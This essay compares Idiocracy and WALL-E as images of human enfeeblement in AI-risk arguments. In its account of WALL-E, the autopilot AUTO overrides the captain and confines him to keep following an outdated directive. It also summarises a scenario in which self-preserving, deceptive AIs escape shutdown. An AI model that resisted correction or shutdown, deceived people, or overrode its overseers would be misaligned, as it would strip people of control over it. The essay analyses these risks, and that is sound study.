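# Idiocracy and WALL-E as images of human enfeeblement in the AI debate

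## What causes the decline in each film?

In Mike Judge's *Idiocracy* (2006), people become less intelligent over five centuries because less intelligent people have more children. In Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* (2008), people become physically weak and dependent after generations on a spaceship where machines do almost everything for them. People who fear that reliance on AI will erode human abilities often mention one or both films, but only *WALL-E* attributes the decline to reliance on machines. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites *WALL-E*.

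Some terms help to distinguish the different losses. *Enfeeblement* is the loss of human abilities across a society because machines do the work that used to exercise them. An individual can lose abilities this way in more than one form. A translator who hands all her work to software for ten years and then translates badly without it has undergone *deskilling*, the weakening of an existing skill through lack of use. Her student, who used the software from his first lesson, shows a *failure to acquire skill*, because the software did the practice that would have taught him. *Dependence* means being unable to stop using a system without serious loss, whether or not anyone's skills have declined. For example, a hospital full of excellent surgeons still depends on its electricity supply. *Disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over what happens. It can also occur while people stay capable,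 as when a skilled crew cannot access the controls of its own ship.

### Idiocracy

In Idiocracy, the US Army picks Corporal Joe Bauers, a librarian, for a year of suspended animation in 2005 because he tests as the most average man in the armed forces. The other subject is Rita, a prostitute. The officer in charge goes to jail, everyone forgets the experiment, and the two wake in 2505, when a garbage avalanche uncovers their chambers. The people they meet speak crude English, live for junk entertainment and cannot work out why their crops are dying. An IQ test shows that Joe is now the most intelligent person alive, because everyone else's intelligence has fallen below his.

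*Idiocracy* attributes the decline to differences in birth rates. In the prologue, a narrator describes a turning point in human evolution, over scenes of a professional couple who keep putting off children and a man called Clevon whose family keeps growing. The narrator says natural selection came to "simply reward those who reproduced the most". Over five centuries, intelligent people have few children or none, less intelligent people have many, and average intelligence falls. This is the film's *hereditary-decline premise*. Reverse Shot's *Born Again* connects it with eugenics, and Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) calls it plain wrong.

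On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter argued that the opening of Idiocracy never refers to genetics and could just as well be about upbringing, since the children of rich parents get a better education. Another replied by quoting the narrator's lines about evolution and natural selection, which seem to settle the question. The radio programme Fresh Air's *Mike Judge* (2010) likewise included a summary in which evolution has bred the intelligence out of humanity.

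The idea behind *Idiocracy* is much older than the film. In Cyril Kornbluth's story "The Marching Morons", which *Galaxy Science Fiction* published in April 1951, a con man named John Barlow also wakes from suspended animation into a world of vapid entertainment and lurid advertising. As in the film, the world has declined because clever people had small families and everyone else had large ones. Three million clever people secretly manage five billion others, whose average IQ is 45, and work themselves to exhaustion to prevent collapse. Barlow's solution is to kill the majority by persuading them to board rockets for a fictitious paradise on Venus, using methods borrowed from Nazi propaganda. The disgusted elite then put him on a rocket too.

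*Idiocracy* has no hidden elite. Automatic systems that a person of very little ability can operate keep its society more or less running. The hospital is the best example, and *St. God's*, a page on Sci-fi Interfaces, a website that reviews the machines in films as if they were real products, goes through it device by device. A nurse at the check-in desk listens to Joe with a finger hovering over a panel of 48 unlabelled pictures. When he says he doesn't know where he is, she presses the one of a shrugging stick figure, and a talking badge on her blouse tells him where to go next. He arrives at a diagnosis bay built like a car wash. An attendant hands him three identical metal probes, one for the mouth, one for the ear and one for the rectum, then loses track of which is which. The machine detects the mistake and beeps, but only after it has happened.

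The check-in panel is the closest the film comes to enfeeblement in the sense defined above. The reviewer at Sci-fi Interfaces points out that it would pass a usability test, because the nurse finds it easy and the badge stops her from giving the wrong directions, but that it also lets her "just stay dumb". The reviewer suggests having two nurses code each patient separately and rewarding whichever one the diagnosis proves right, so that the job would teach them something. This is a good observation about design, but the word "stay" implies that the panel didn't cause the problem. It spares the nurse from learning, but it didn't make her, the patients or the man with the probes the way they are.

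Elsewhere in *Idiocracy*, machines fail and nobody can fix them. A robot floor cleaner announces that the floor is clean while repeatedly bumping into a cabinet. A fast-food kiosk charges a woman for an empty box. When she protests that her children are starving, it sprays her with a sedative mist, declares her an unfit mother and assigns her children to the custody of the restaurant chain. Part of the kiosk's roof fell onto a parked car so long ago that the car has rusted. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Carl's Junior* concludes that Judge is mocking badly and inhumanely designed systems rather than automation as such. That fits the scene, because a sensible human attendant who could issue a refund would have solved the woman's problem, but there are no sensible attendants left in 2505.

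In *Idiocracy*, advertising and corporate power do more damage than any single device. Farmers irrigate their fields with Brawndo, a sports drink, because its parent company has bought the agencies that regulate food, farming and broadcasting. The drink's electrolytes have slowly ruined the topsoil. The president puts Joe in charge of the problem. When Joe proposes using water, the cabinet answers with Brawndo's advertising jingle, which is all they know about the subject. He switches the irrigation to water anyway. Brawndo's share price falls to zero and a computer automatically lays off the company's workforce, leaving half the population out of work. The riots that follow lead to Joe's arrest and a death sentence.

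The layoff computer in Idiocracy is a small joke but a good example of dependence combined with disempowerment, since half the country lives off one company and no human decides whether to dismiss them. But neither the computer nor the company starts the decline. The prologue attributes it entirely to birth rates and would work without any machines in the story. The machines help people who could not otherwise hold a job or see a doctor, but fail them when anything unusual happens. The company could not have persuaded a competent agriculture department to water wheat with its bad product.

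Joe escapes execution when a cameraman shows the stadium crowd that the crops are sprouting. He later becomes president, and the narrator credits him with starting the chain of events that reverses humanity's dumbing-down. Joe and Rita have three children, the smartest in the world, while his vice-president, Frito, has eight wives and 32 of the dumbest children. By the prologue's reasoning, these family sizes would make humanity dumber, so it is unclear how the reversal could work.

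### WALL-E

Stanton's film also begins with a ruined planet, and a company is again partly responsible. In 2805 garbage still covers the Earth, left over from an age of rampant consumerism under Buy n Large, a corporation so dominant that its chief executive was also President of Earth. Around 700 years earlier the company moved humanity onto giant starliners and left robots behind to compact the trash. Its billboards are still running when WALL-E, the last working robot, rolls past them. In the screenplay, available online as *wall e script*, they advertise a five-year cruise aboard the Axiom, the "jewel of the BNL fleet", with round-the-clock service from a "fully automated crew".

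The five-year trip lasted seven centuries. The passengers lie in hovering chairs with a screen in front of their faces, drinking meals from cups and talking by video to people who may be floating right beside them. They are very fat, their limbs are short and soft, and anyone who falls out of a chair has to wait for a robot to help. When WALL-E disrupts the routines of two passengers, John and Mary, they are startled to discover their surroundings and each other.

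Stanton based the decline in *WALL-E* on disuse atrophy, the bone loss that astronauts risk on long voyages without proper gravity. An adviser to NASA had told him about it, and he extended the idea from weightlessness to convenience. He told CinemaBlend, in *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, that the same wasting would set in if people had no reason to do anything and technology made it "that easy to never get up". He told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that he started by asking what would become of people who had health care, food and a perpetual holiday. His answer was "big babies" who have no reason to grow up, and he denied that he was commenting on obesity. He was at least as interested in how people had lost all direct contact with one another.

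Low gravity is still part of the story, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books blamed both it and nonstop pampering for the state of the passengers. "Comfort and disuse" is therefore a slight simplification, but it is still the better summary because pampering, unlike low gravity, explains why nobody looks up from a screen and why the captain knows almost nothing about Earth.

The passengers of 2805 in *WALL-E* never acquired the skills they lack, because robots have carried, fed and taught them since infancy (one lesson is that B stands for Buy n Large, "your very best friend"). Their distant ancestors may have undergone deskilling over the previous seven hundred years. Stanton complicated this account a little in the CinemaBlend interview by bringing in neoteny, the keeping of infant features into adulthood, and suggesting that nature stops supplying the parts a creature doesn't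 use. Taken literally, that would be a change in heredity, which would move the film closer to *Idiocracy*. The plot doesn't support this reading. The passengers are on their feet by the last scenes, which suggests that they lacked little more than practice and a reason to stand.

The captain is the clearest case. Pixar describes his job as checking and rechecking the ship's status with the autopilot, AUTO. Stanton wanted him to seem unchallenged rather than unintelligent, and dropped an early gag in which he wore his hat upside down. When the probe robot EVE returns from Earth with evidence of a living plant, the captain has no idea what to do. He learns that placing the plant in a detector will send the ship home, watches EVE's recordings of Earth, and decides to go back. He quickly becomes a competent commander.

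AUTO stops the captain, which introduces a second problem that has little to do with physical weakness. In 2110, about when the five-year cruise should have ended, Buy n Large's chief executive concluded that the cleanup had failed and recorded a secret directive, A113, ordering the autopilots never to return to Earth. The order was reasonable at the time. By 2805 plants are growing again and the reason for the order is disappearing, but AUTO still follows it. It has the plant stolen and locks the captain in his quarters when he tries to overrule the directive.

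*The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (Ghaffar, 2022), an engineer's reading of the film, finds in it warnings against over-reliance and against giving robots full autonomy. The warning about over-reliance is hard to dispute. The one about autonomy needs a qualification, because AUTO, the ship's autopilot, has no goals of its own. It is following a human's order long after that person could reconsider it, and without telling the people the order affects.

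That makes the Axiom a case of disempowerment as well as enfeeblement, and people can be disempowered without being enfeebled. A physically fit crew of trained engineers would still have sailed under directive A113, because nobody had told them that it existed. Physical weakness matters at the end, when the captain fools AUTO with an image of the plant, struggles out of his chair and reaches the manual override. The override had always been there, but the ship had lacked a captain who knew he had a reason to use it and could stand up to do so.

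*Pixar's Original WALL-E Ending Would Have Echoed Another Sci-Fi Classic* (Seibold, 2026) describes a much bleaker version that Stanton considered, in which the people on the ship were blobs of jelly who no longer knew they were human, and the robots were to rebel against them. In the finished film, people can grow out of their decline. Stanton told Movie Mom, in *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’*, that the step from infant to toddler let him show humanity starting over. By Stanton's estimate, half of a test audience expected the passengers to die out soon after landing. Pixar added an end-credits sequence in which humans and robots rebuild the Earth together.

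| | *Idiocracy* | *WALL-E* |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of decline | Heredity: less intelligent people have more children for 500 years | Comfort and disuse for some 700 years, with low gravity contributing |
| Role of machines | They prop up a society already in decline, and often fail it | They do all the work, which brings on the decline; AUTO also obeys an outdated order |
| Loss of mind | Severe: reasoning, language and basic knowledge | Partial: knowledge and attention go, intelligence remains |
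| Loss of body | Not a theme | Severe: strength, bone and the habit of walking |
| Loss of control | Companies and automatic systems run food, regulation and jobs | The autopilot decides where the ship may go |
| Who benefits | Brawndo and other brands, until the share price collapses | Buy n Large at first; by 2805, nobody |
| Reversed? | The narrator says so, though the birth rates suggest otherwise | Yes: the captain regains control, and the credits show a recovery |

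## How does the enfeeblement argument work, and why does it cite WALL-E?

According to the enfeeblement argument, people could lose the ability to run their own civilisation because machines run it well for them. This could happen without a hostile AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), and other writers on AI risk have since developed the argument.

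### Where the argument comes from

Russell starts with how much learning a civilisation needs. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if each spent about ten years learning how to keep their society going, the total is about a trillion person-years. A book can store the knowledge of how a sewage system works but can't run one, so every generation has had to learn that knowledge again. An advanced AI system could both hold the knowledge and act on it. Russell fears that people would then stop learning and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase from his book that Rousse (2026) quotes in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*.

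That is also a fair description of the humans in *WALL-E*. In a podcast interview, Russell called the overuse of AI the "WALL-E problem" and listed it as a third way for AI to go wrong, besides people misusing it or losing control of it.

Russell also recommends E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview about his book, he described its world as one where everyone's needs are met, nobody has a useful job, and people pass the time giving and attending remote lectures. Forster's characters forget how the Machine works, and their civilisation dies when it breaks down. In *WALL-E*, the Axiom's machines still work after 700 years. Forster's story therefore better illustrates how fragile a dependent society is, while *WALL-E* better illustrates what comfort could do to people even if the machines never failed.

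Critch and Krueger (2020) list enfeeblement as a separate risk in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They define it as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because AI systems assist or interfere with them. Their report is about human extinction, and they treat enfeeblement mostly as an indirect cause, because weakened people and institutions might mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit, including AI. They mention no film in the entry, and elsewhere in the list they warn that associating AI risk with science fiction could stop people from taking it seriously.

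*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement as one of eight speculative hazards. In this scenario, know-how erodes as people delegate increasingly important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends on machines completely, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) expanded this description into a paragraph. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, classes enfeeblement as a systemic risk, meaning one that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

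### The steps of the 2023 version

The paragraph in the overview belongs to a section on the automated economy, which is part of a chapter on AI races. Together they give an argument with six steps:

1. AIs do more and more jobs faster and more cheaply than people. Companies that replace their workers beat companies that don't, much as industrial looms beat manual ones.
2. People hand over further functions because it is convenient.
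3. AI makes society's problems more complex and faster-moving, and the only feasible way to cope is to rely on AI even more.
4. Once AIs do nearly all intellectual work, and eventually physical work too, people have little reason to gain knowledge or skills.
5. People lose their know-how and their understanding of how civilisation works.
6. They become completely dependent on AIs.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention *WALL-E* at the last step of their argument. The film fits well there because its passengers are helpless only for lack of a need to learn. *Idiocracy*, whose premise is hereditary decline, would have been a poor choice.

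The film leaves out step 3, though, because life on the Axiom is extremely simple. The captain could have understood his ship at any time if he had been curious about it. In the overview, people also stop understanding their world because it has become too complicated and too fast for them, which would be much harder to fix. A film can show what the end state might look like, but it isn't evidence that the earlier steps lead there.

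The overview also tells the sequence as a short story, "Autonomous Economy". People first let AIs draft their emails. Companies then automate whole departments to keep up with rivals, and the AIs deal increasingly with one another. Business becomes too fast for humans to follow, which becomes a reason to give the AIs still more control. The story then comes close to describing life aboard the Axiom, the spaceship in WALL-E. People stop learning, lose the capacity to look after themselves, and lose social skills because their AI companions require no compromise.

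The ending is much darker than Pixar's. Some people in the story want rights for AIs, so switching off all the AIs is no longer an option. Competition has meanwhile favoured systems that deceive people and protect themselves, and these systems then pursue their own goals with catastrophic results. Nobody can prevent the catastrophe because humans have become enfeebled, and Critch and Krueger give enfeeblement a similar role.

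### How a society can lose a skill that nobody forgets

Most of the argument rests on people never learning skills rather than on deskilling. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who each work for 25 years, so 40 retire every year and 40 newcomers replace them. Then AI takes over most of the beginners' work, and employers train only 10 newcomers a year. The profession now shrinks by 30 people a year. After 25 years it has 250 practitioners, all trained after the change and, let us assume, all good at the job. No one has lost their skill in this example; the profession shrank because 750 people who would have joined it were never trained.

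If employers then resumed training 40 people a year, the profession would take another 25 years to return to 1,000 practitioners. If they had trained nobody in the meantime, no one would be left to teach the newcomers.

A profession can often shrink without causing a problem. Few people today could weave cloth on a manual loom, and civilisation is no worse off. The loss of individual skills is therefore not enough for the argument, which needs a loss so broad that it includes the ability to check, repair and replace the machines themselves. Russell's point about books and sewage systems is the best reason to think AI could cause such a loss. Industrial looms still needed people who understood them, whereas sufficiently capable AI could maintain itself.

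### Competition or convenience?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) calls competition the driving force. In his scenario, people check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years in which it needs no correction. For example, after a year of giving an AI detailed instructions for writing advertisements, a company finds that it can simply ask for a new campaign. Companies and countries that resist this lose to competitors that don't.

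Step 1 clearly depends on competition, and step 3 probably does too, since people with no rivals could wait until a human had understood what was going on. Step 2 doesn't, because people may also give up functions "out of convenience", as Hendrycks and colleagues write. The later steps follow once machines do the work, whatever the reason for handing it over. In *WALL-E*, the passengers decline through this kind of convenience, even though Buy n Large has no competitors left.

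The remedy depends on the cause of enfeeblement. If competition is the main cause, no company or country can solve the problem alone, but a law or a treaty might. If convenience is enough to cause it, people in a world with a single, careful AI developer could still end up like the Axiom's passengers, and a treaty wouldn't help because there would be no race to stop.

Step 4 seems the most doubtful, because people learn languages, musical instruments and the history of railways without being paid to. Russell anticipated this objection in the 80,000 Hours interview. He argued that scientific curiosity grew out of thousands of years of culture rather than human nature, and that grades, honours and Nobel prizes for learning exist mostly because learning was useful. Once it stops being useful, he thinks they could decay very rapidly.

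That is speculation about a situation nobody has ever been in. But a narrower version of the worry is hard to dismiss. Even if people go on learning things for pleasure, such as the violin, they may not learn the skills society needs. Probably too few would study wastewater treatment, for example.

### Flourishing and control

The overview's passage concludes that humanity "is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control". These two claims need separate support, because either could be true without the other.

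The claim about flourishing is a judgement about what makes a life good. The passengers on the Axiom are comfortable and seem content, and someone who thinks only contentment matters could deny that anything is wrong with their lives. The overview's passage doesn't argue for its judgement. Russell calls a future without purpose a disaster, and mentions it alongside nuclear war and climate change. Grey and Segerie describe loss of purpose separately from enfeeblement, as a risk for people who are safe and materially comfortable. The separation makes sense because a researcher whose work an AI can do better may lose her purpose without getting worse at research.

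The claim about control is more factual, but it doesn't depend on enfeeblement. Critch and Krueger describe a route to disempowerment that leaves everyone's abilities intact. In their scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more transparent and efficient. Similar corporations spread to mining, oil drilling and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy without any humans in it. Humanity then loses its influence over them because, however skilled people are, they have nothing the corporations need to buy.

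In the overview's first step, workers who lose their jobs lose influence long before they lose their know-how. Enfeeblement mainly makes the loss of control harder to undo. Skilled people who have lost control could still run a power station or a ministry if they got the chance, but people who had never learned how would have to leave the machines in charge, even if the machines would hand over control.

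Disobedience like AUTO's is a further danger, which Russell treats as a separate problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview he criticised the standard way of building AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective and has no reason to listen when people object. AUTO behaves this way when it puts directive A113 above the captain's orders. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, so that they treat a human's objection as information. A more deferential AUTO would have turned the ship around when the captain asked, but the passengers would still have been enfeebled.

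### Would the loss be permanent?

Russell thinks enfeeblement would be very hard to reverse, and "Autonomous Economy" calls reversing it "intractable". Yet the humans in *WALL-E* recover after seven centuries. *Dystopian Technologies in Pixar's WALL-E*, an essay in Confluence, concludes that people can rebel against the numbing effects of technology if they recognise themselves and connect with the world outside it. This fits the captain, who gets his motivation from a plant brought from outside.

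The film makes the rest of his recovery easy, because the ship's computer answers his questions and nothing vital breaks down while he learns. Forster's characters don't have these advantages. A real society might, if its AI systems still worked and could be used for teaching. Lost know-how would then make recovery slow, as in the example of the profession, but not impossible. To show that the loss is permanent, the argument needs something more, such as people who don't want to relearn or machines that prevent it. "Autonomous Economy" includes both reluctant people and self-preserving machines, which suggests that its argument wasn't meant to rely on lost know-how alone.

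### What could prevent it?

In their chapter on AI races, Hendrycks and colleagues make six suggestions: safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of important decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. These make sense as ways to slow a race, but none is about keeping people skilled. Human oversight depends on skill, because a person who has to approve a decision must know enough to reject it. The captain's routine checks on the Axiom are a kind of human oversight, but for most of his career he wouldn't have known what to do if a check had found a problem.

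Critch and Krueger want society to agree on measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, and to keep tracking them along with physical health, so that someone notices a decline. This is cheap and sensible, but it could miss a lot. The shrinking profession in the example above would hardly affect national averages, and its members would test normally. To catch that kind of loss, somebody would also have to count how many people can still do each important job and how many are learning it. Critch and Krueger also point out that much of the research on how media technology affects health is observational, which makes it hard to determine cause and effect.

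Russell thinks the remedy is mostly cultural, and that people would have to value "autonomy, agency, and ability" for their own sake. He also told 80,000 Hours that a properly designed machine would take into account that people don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, and would occasionally tell someone to tie their own shoelaces, as parents do with a child. But he has said that people are short-sighted and lazy, and that he is afraid they would override such machines. They could also switch to a machine that never refuses. Companies whose assistants sometimes refuse will lose customers this way, so even the cultural remedy might need regulation to survive competition.

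Rousse argues that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. The deeper loss, on this view, is of the capacity to care, by which Rousse means being involved enough in the world for things to matter. Caring in this sense consists of skills that need practice:

- Receptivity is openness to being struck by something one didn't plan for, which an app that removes every surprise makes less likely.
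- Articulation is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words, and people don't practise it when an AI writes their arguments for them.
- Commitment under uncertainty means taking a stand without guarantees.
- Coordination means making requests and promises to other people and holding one another to them.

Designers should therefore ask whether a system gives people occasions to use these skills or takes the occasions away.

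The captain's story partly supports Rousse, because the captain's fascination with Earth comes first and leads him to become a competent commander. But designing for care is an incomplete remedy for the loss of control, since a society could care deeply about clean water and still have too few engineers to provide it. Rousse's proposal also faces the same commercial problem as Russell's shoelace example, because many customers will prefer the system that writes the whole argument for them.

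## How are the films used in public debate, and is the comparison fair?

In public debate, *WALL-E* usually stands for comfort that makes people helpless, and *Idiocracy* for a society that is getting stupider. *WALL-E* fits the worry that AI will enfeeble people fairly well. People who use *Idiocracy* to express the same worry keep the film's outcome but attribute it to people no longer using their brains, while the film's narrator blames birth rates.

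### WALL-E as a warning about comfort

*A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020), part of a series on the technology news site TNW, describes "Wall-E syndrome" as the fear that people will become oblivious and rely on machines for even the simplest tasks. The article acknowledges that the syndrome is "not a real thing", and its evidence is thin, namely that few people now know phone numbers by heart or remember their appointments without a screen.

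The same writer doubts that history supports the fear, arguing that cars replaced horse-drawn buggies over nearly a century without putting transport workers out of business, and that if search engines disappeared, some people would still know how to read, write and pass on information. The point about search engines is reasonable, but the one about cars is less reassuring because cars, like industrial looms, still needed people who understood them. The writer also raises the darker possibility that AI keeps people so happy and healthy that they don't notice passing the point of no return.

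Armon Dadgar, a co-founder of the cloud software company HashiCorp, wrote in GeekWire in 2026 that people already live in a "WALL-E economy" of apps that serve convenience and vice, and that AI will make it smarter and more harmful. He argued that people let these services tell them what to wear, what to buy and how to vote in exchange for comfort.

Dadgar's examples include food delivery, social media, chatbots that act as romantic partners, and betting apps that could use AI to notice when a frequent gambler has stopped and lure him back with free credit. These may be serious harms, but most of them aren't enfeeblement. A gambler who loses his savings to an app hasn't lost an ability. Dadgar comes closest to the film when he argues that people who get used to "frictionless" chatbots will find real people harder to deal with, which would be a loss of social skill. His evidence is weak in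 places. For example, he blames phones for loneliness and teenagers' mental health problems even though he concedes that correlation isn't causation.

Dadgar recommends deliberately keeping some friction in daily life, and hopes that regulation will follow a change in attitudes, as it did with cigarettes. He dismisses the idea of taxing AI companies to pay everyone a basic income as "WALL-Esque". That seems too quick, because people with a basic income could spend their time studying or sitting idle like the passengers in WALL-E. Russell's argument raises the same open question about which they would be motivated to do.

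### Idiocracy as a warning about stupidity

People used *Idiocracy* as a political insult long before the current debate about AI. According to Reason's *'Idiocracy' predicted our world, but not in the way you think* (2026), people on message boards were asking by 2008 whether the film was coming true, and the magazine called Donald Trump "the Idiocracy candidate" in a 2015 headline without needing to explain the phrase. Gizmodo (2016) noted that conservatives use the comparison as readily as liberals, and that the "dumber" people tend to be whoever the speaker disagrees with.

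Judge has gone along with the comparison, usually as a joke. In 2016 he told the Daily Beast, in remarks reprinted by Gizmodo, that every other comment he got on Twitter was about the film now being a documentary. He was struck that Carl's Jr., the burger chain whose kiosk sedates a mother in the film, had announced "a completely robotic, non-employee store", and that Trump, like the film's president, had a past in professional wrestling. "I guess I was 450 years off!" he said. The Hill's *'Idiocracy' creator says it might have been too optimistic* reports that he later told The New York Times Magazine he wasn't sure the United States would still exist in 2505.

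These matches are funny, but they don't show whether people are becoming less intelligent, because a restaurant can operate without staff without its customers becoming any less intelligent.

More recently, writers have applied the film to AI. *Don't Let AI Make You Dumber* (2025), from Kennesaw State University, compares the brain to a muscle and warns that "a few generations of people not using their brains very much" could lead to a world like *Idiocracy*. It argues that adults who let AI solve their problems would get worse at solving them, and that children who never had to solve a problem might not develop the ability at all. PPC Land, a marketing news site, says corporate influence and automated systems have made the film's society intellectually helpless. The PPC Land article doesn't mention until its last sentence that the real decline may come about "through different mechanisms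 than originally portrayed", which is an important difference.

### Why the change of cause matters

In *Idiocracy*, people become stupid through heredity, not by letting machines think for them. Using the film to warn about relying on AI replaces heredity with disuse, which changes how the decline would have to work, even if the result looks the same.

In *Idiocracy*, each generation inherits less ability than the last. The effects of disuse don't accumulate this way. A man who has never read a map doesn't pass on a worse sense of direction through his genes, and his daughter can still learn if someone teaches her. The loss builds up over generations only if teaching fails too, as when a profession stops training newcomers and eventually has nobody left to train them. That could happen, but a good school could interrupt it at any point, whereas on the film's premise the school would have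 less able children to teach every year.

The remedies differ too. The Kennesaw State writer suggests that workers do every fifth or tenth task without AI, and that employers accept slower work on average. This is a sensible precaution if people lose skills through disuse. It would be useless if the decline were hereditary, since the obvious remedies would then concern who has children.

The change makes the comparison less insulting, because the idiots in the political version are always other people, while disuse can happen to anyone. The Kennesaw State writer is plainly worried about readers who are tempted to skip the thinking. But *WALL-E* already shows a decline caused by disuse, so someone with that worry would do better to cite it.

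Sci-fi Interfaces' *Idiocracy is secretly about super AI* (2019) applies the film to AI without changing the cause of human decline in the story. Joe and Rita are ordinary people, but they outthink everyone in 2505 so easily that the reviewer treats them as stand-ins for superintelligent AI. Joe gets out of prison by telling a guard that he is due for release. When the cabinet can't follow his real explanation for switching the crops to water, he persuades them by claiming that he can talk to plants.

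The reviewer means this as a warning, not as a case for letting a superior intelligence take charge. Joe and Rita happen to be kind, but the same advantage would be disastrous in someone who cared only about making paper clips. This is a good use of the film, because Joe is right about the water but the cabinet can't tell, and would probably have believed a liar with a worse plan. A society enfeebled by AI would have the same trouble judging an AI's advice, regardless of how its people became incapable.

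### Is intelligence falling because of who has children?

Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average score is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021) cites two meta-analyses which found that average scores, measured against a fixed standard, rose by about three points a decade during the 20th century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. The Sci-fi Interfaces reviewer thinks it refutes *Idiocracy*, and suggests that the story would work better if a time traveller went backwards and met the idiots of the Renaissance.

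The rise in scores alone doesn't settle the matter. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) points out that higher scores don't mean younger generations are "smarter" in practice, and some skills, such as rote calculation, have declined. Better food, health care and schooling could also have raised scores while heredity was slowly lowering them. When scores began to fall in some countries, several researchers suspected that the environmental gains had stopped and were no longer hiding the hereditary decline.

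Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this using military test scores for the vast majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, and official records that identified brothers. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later.

Suppose the average intelligence score drops by three points between men born in 1980 and men born in 1990. If the cause is that less intelligent parents are having more children, the later group contains more sons from low-scoring families. But full brothers get their genes from the same two parents, so a man born in 1990 should score about the same as his brother born in 1980, apart from a small disadvantage that later-born children usually have. If the cause is a change in the environment over the decade, the younger brother should score about three points lower.

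The Norwegian data on brothers fitted the environmental explanation, because the rise, turning point and fall in scores all appeared within families. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg explain that their simplest comparison of brothers showed a smaller fall than the comparison across families, and that the two matched fully only after some corrections. For example, more men had no score towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw data understated the fall. The records also gave no sign that less able people were having more children, and among men, the more able had more.

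The Norwegian data cover only thirty years, against the film's five centuries, but the film depicts a very fast decline. For an average man from 2005 to be the most intelligent person alive in 2505, the average score would have to fall by roughly 90 points, if scores stay as spread out as they are now. That is nearly two points a decade, or about five over the thirty years. A hereditary fall that large should have left a clear gap between the trend across families and the trend among brothers. A much weaker effect could have gone unnoticed, but at a tenth of a point per decade it would lower the average by only five points by 2505.

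The study doesn't identify what caused the fall. Comparing brothers rules out causes they share, but not things that changed between their childhoods, such as schools, media or habits. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) lists several suggested causes. One team attributed the fall in Norwegian arithmetic and vocabulary scores to young men relying on digital tools for calculations and to outdated words in the tests. A later study put more weight on changes in the tests and in which abilities people specialise in. Two researchers did suggest birth rates as a cause of a similar fall in Finland.

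Disuse therefore remains a possible cause, and calculators may well have weakened mental arithmetic. But the Norwegian fall can't be evidence about chatbots, because the youngest men in the study were over thirty when ChatGPT came out.

### Does Idiocracy repeat eugenic ideas?

Eugenics is the idea that a society should improve its population by influencing who has children. The prologue of *Idiocracy* dramatises the fear behind it, and Gizmodo's writer concluded that the film "ultimately advocates for a kind of soft eugenics". Galbraith (2026) complained more generally of the film's "smirking, know-it-all pose" in *"Idiocracy" is still a worthless artifact 20 years later*.

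Defenders read *Idiocracy* as a satire of commercial culture, and Judge's account supports them. According to PPC Land, he had rewatched *2001: A Space Odyssey* and thought it would be funny if the future held "giant Walmarts and the Jerry Springer show" instead of a pristine civilisation. He imagined a graph on which crude language, stupidity and advertising all kept rising. Most of the film fits this reading, including the Brawndo plot.

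The defenders are right about what Judge wanted to mock, and the word "advocates" is too strong, since nobody in the film proposes to control births and Joe saves the harvest with water. But this doesn't excuse the prologue, which blames the decline on heredity. Judge could have blamed advertising and bad television and kept nearly all of his jokes. Some viewers come away believing that a hereditary decline is real. The Sci-fi Interfaces reviewer knows "a lot of smart people" who took the film to be exposing a real pattern. Anyone who uses the film to warn about AI may spread that belief, which doesn't help the warning because the argument about AI doesn't depend on heredity.

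### Does WALL-E treat fatness as laziness?

The TNW writer also objected to the passengers' bodies in *WALL-E*, calling them a "yucky and apparent attempt to make obesity look like the result of laziness". But Stanton said in an interview, quoted in Science Fiction Biology (2008), that he "actually tried to avoid obesity", and he again pointed to astronauts' bone loss.

The bone loss is real, as Discover's *WALL-E's Right* explains. In weightlessness, muscles waste away and calcium leaches from the bones, and astronauts take months to recover from a long stay on the International Space Station even though they exercise hard on board. But wasting makes people weak and frail rather than fat, so it could explain why the passengers can't stand up but not why they are so large. Even Cartoon Brew's *Wall•E and Christianity*, a short post recommending one of Stanton's interviews for its explanation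 of the design, calls the characters "fat babies". Stanton's account is a good answer to the accusation that he set out to mock fat people, but a weaker one to the complaint about how the images look to an audience.

The argument about AI doesn't depend on the passengers in WALL-E being fat. The TNW writer imagines AI managing people's nutrition and medicine so well that they are perfectly healthy and still subservient. That would be a better picture of enfeeblement, because nobody could confuse losing a skill with gaining weight.

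### What can a film add to the argument?

A film can make a slow process vivid. If a country's average test score falls by two points in a decade, or a profession loses a few dozen members a year, hardly anyone will notice. In *Idiocracy*, Joe sleeps through five centuries of decline, so the audience sees the beginning and the end within minutes. *WALL-E* also helps people imagine how its passengers could decline without feeling deprived or having any reason to complain, which is hard to show with a statistic.

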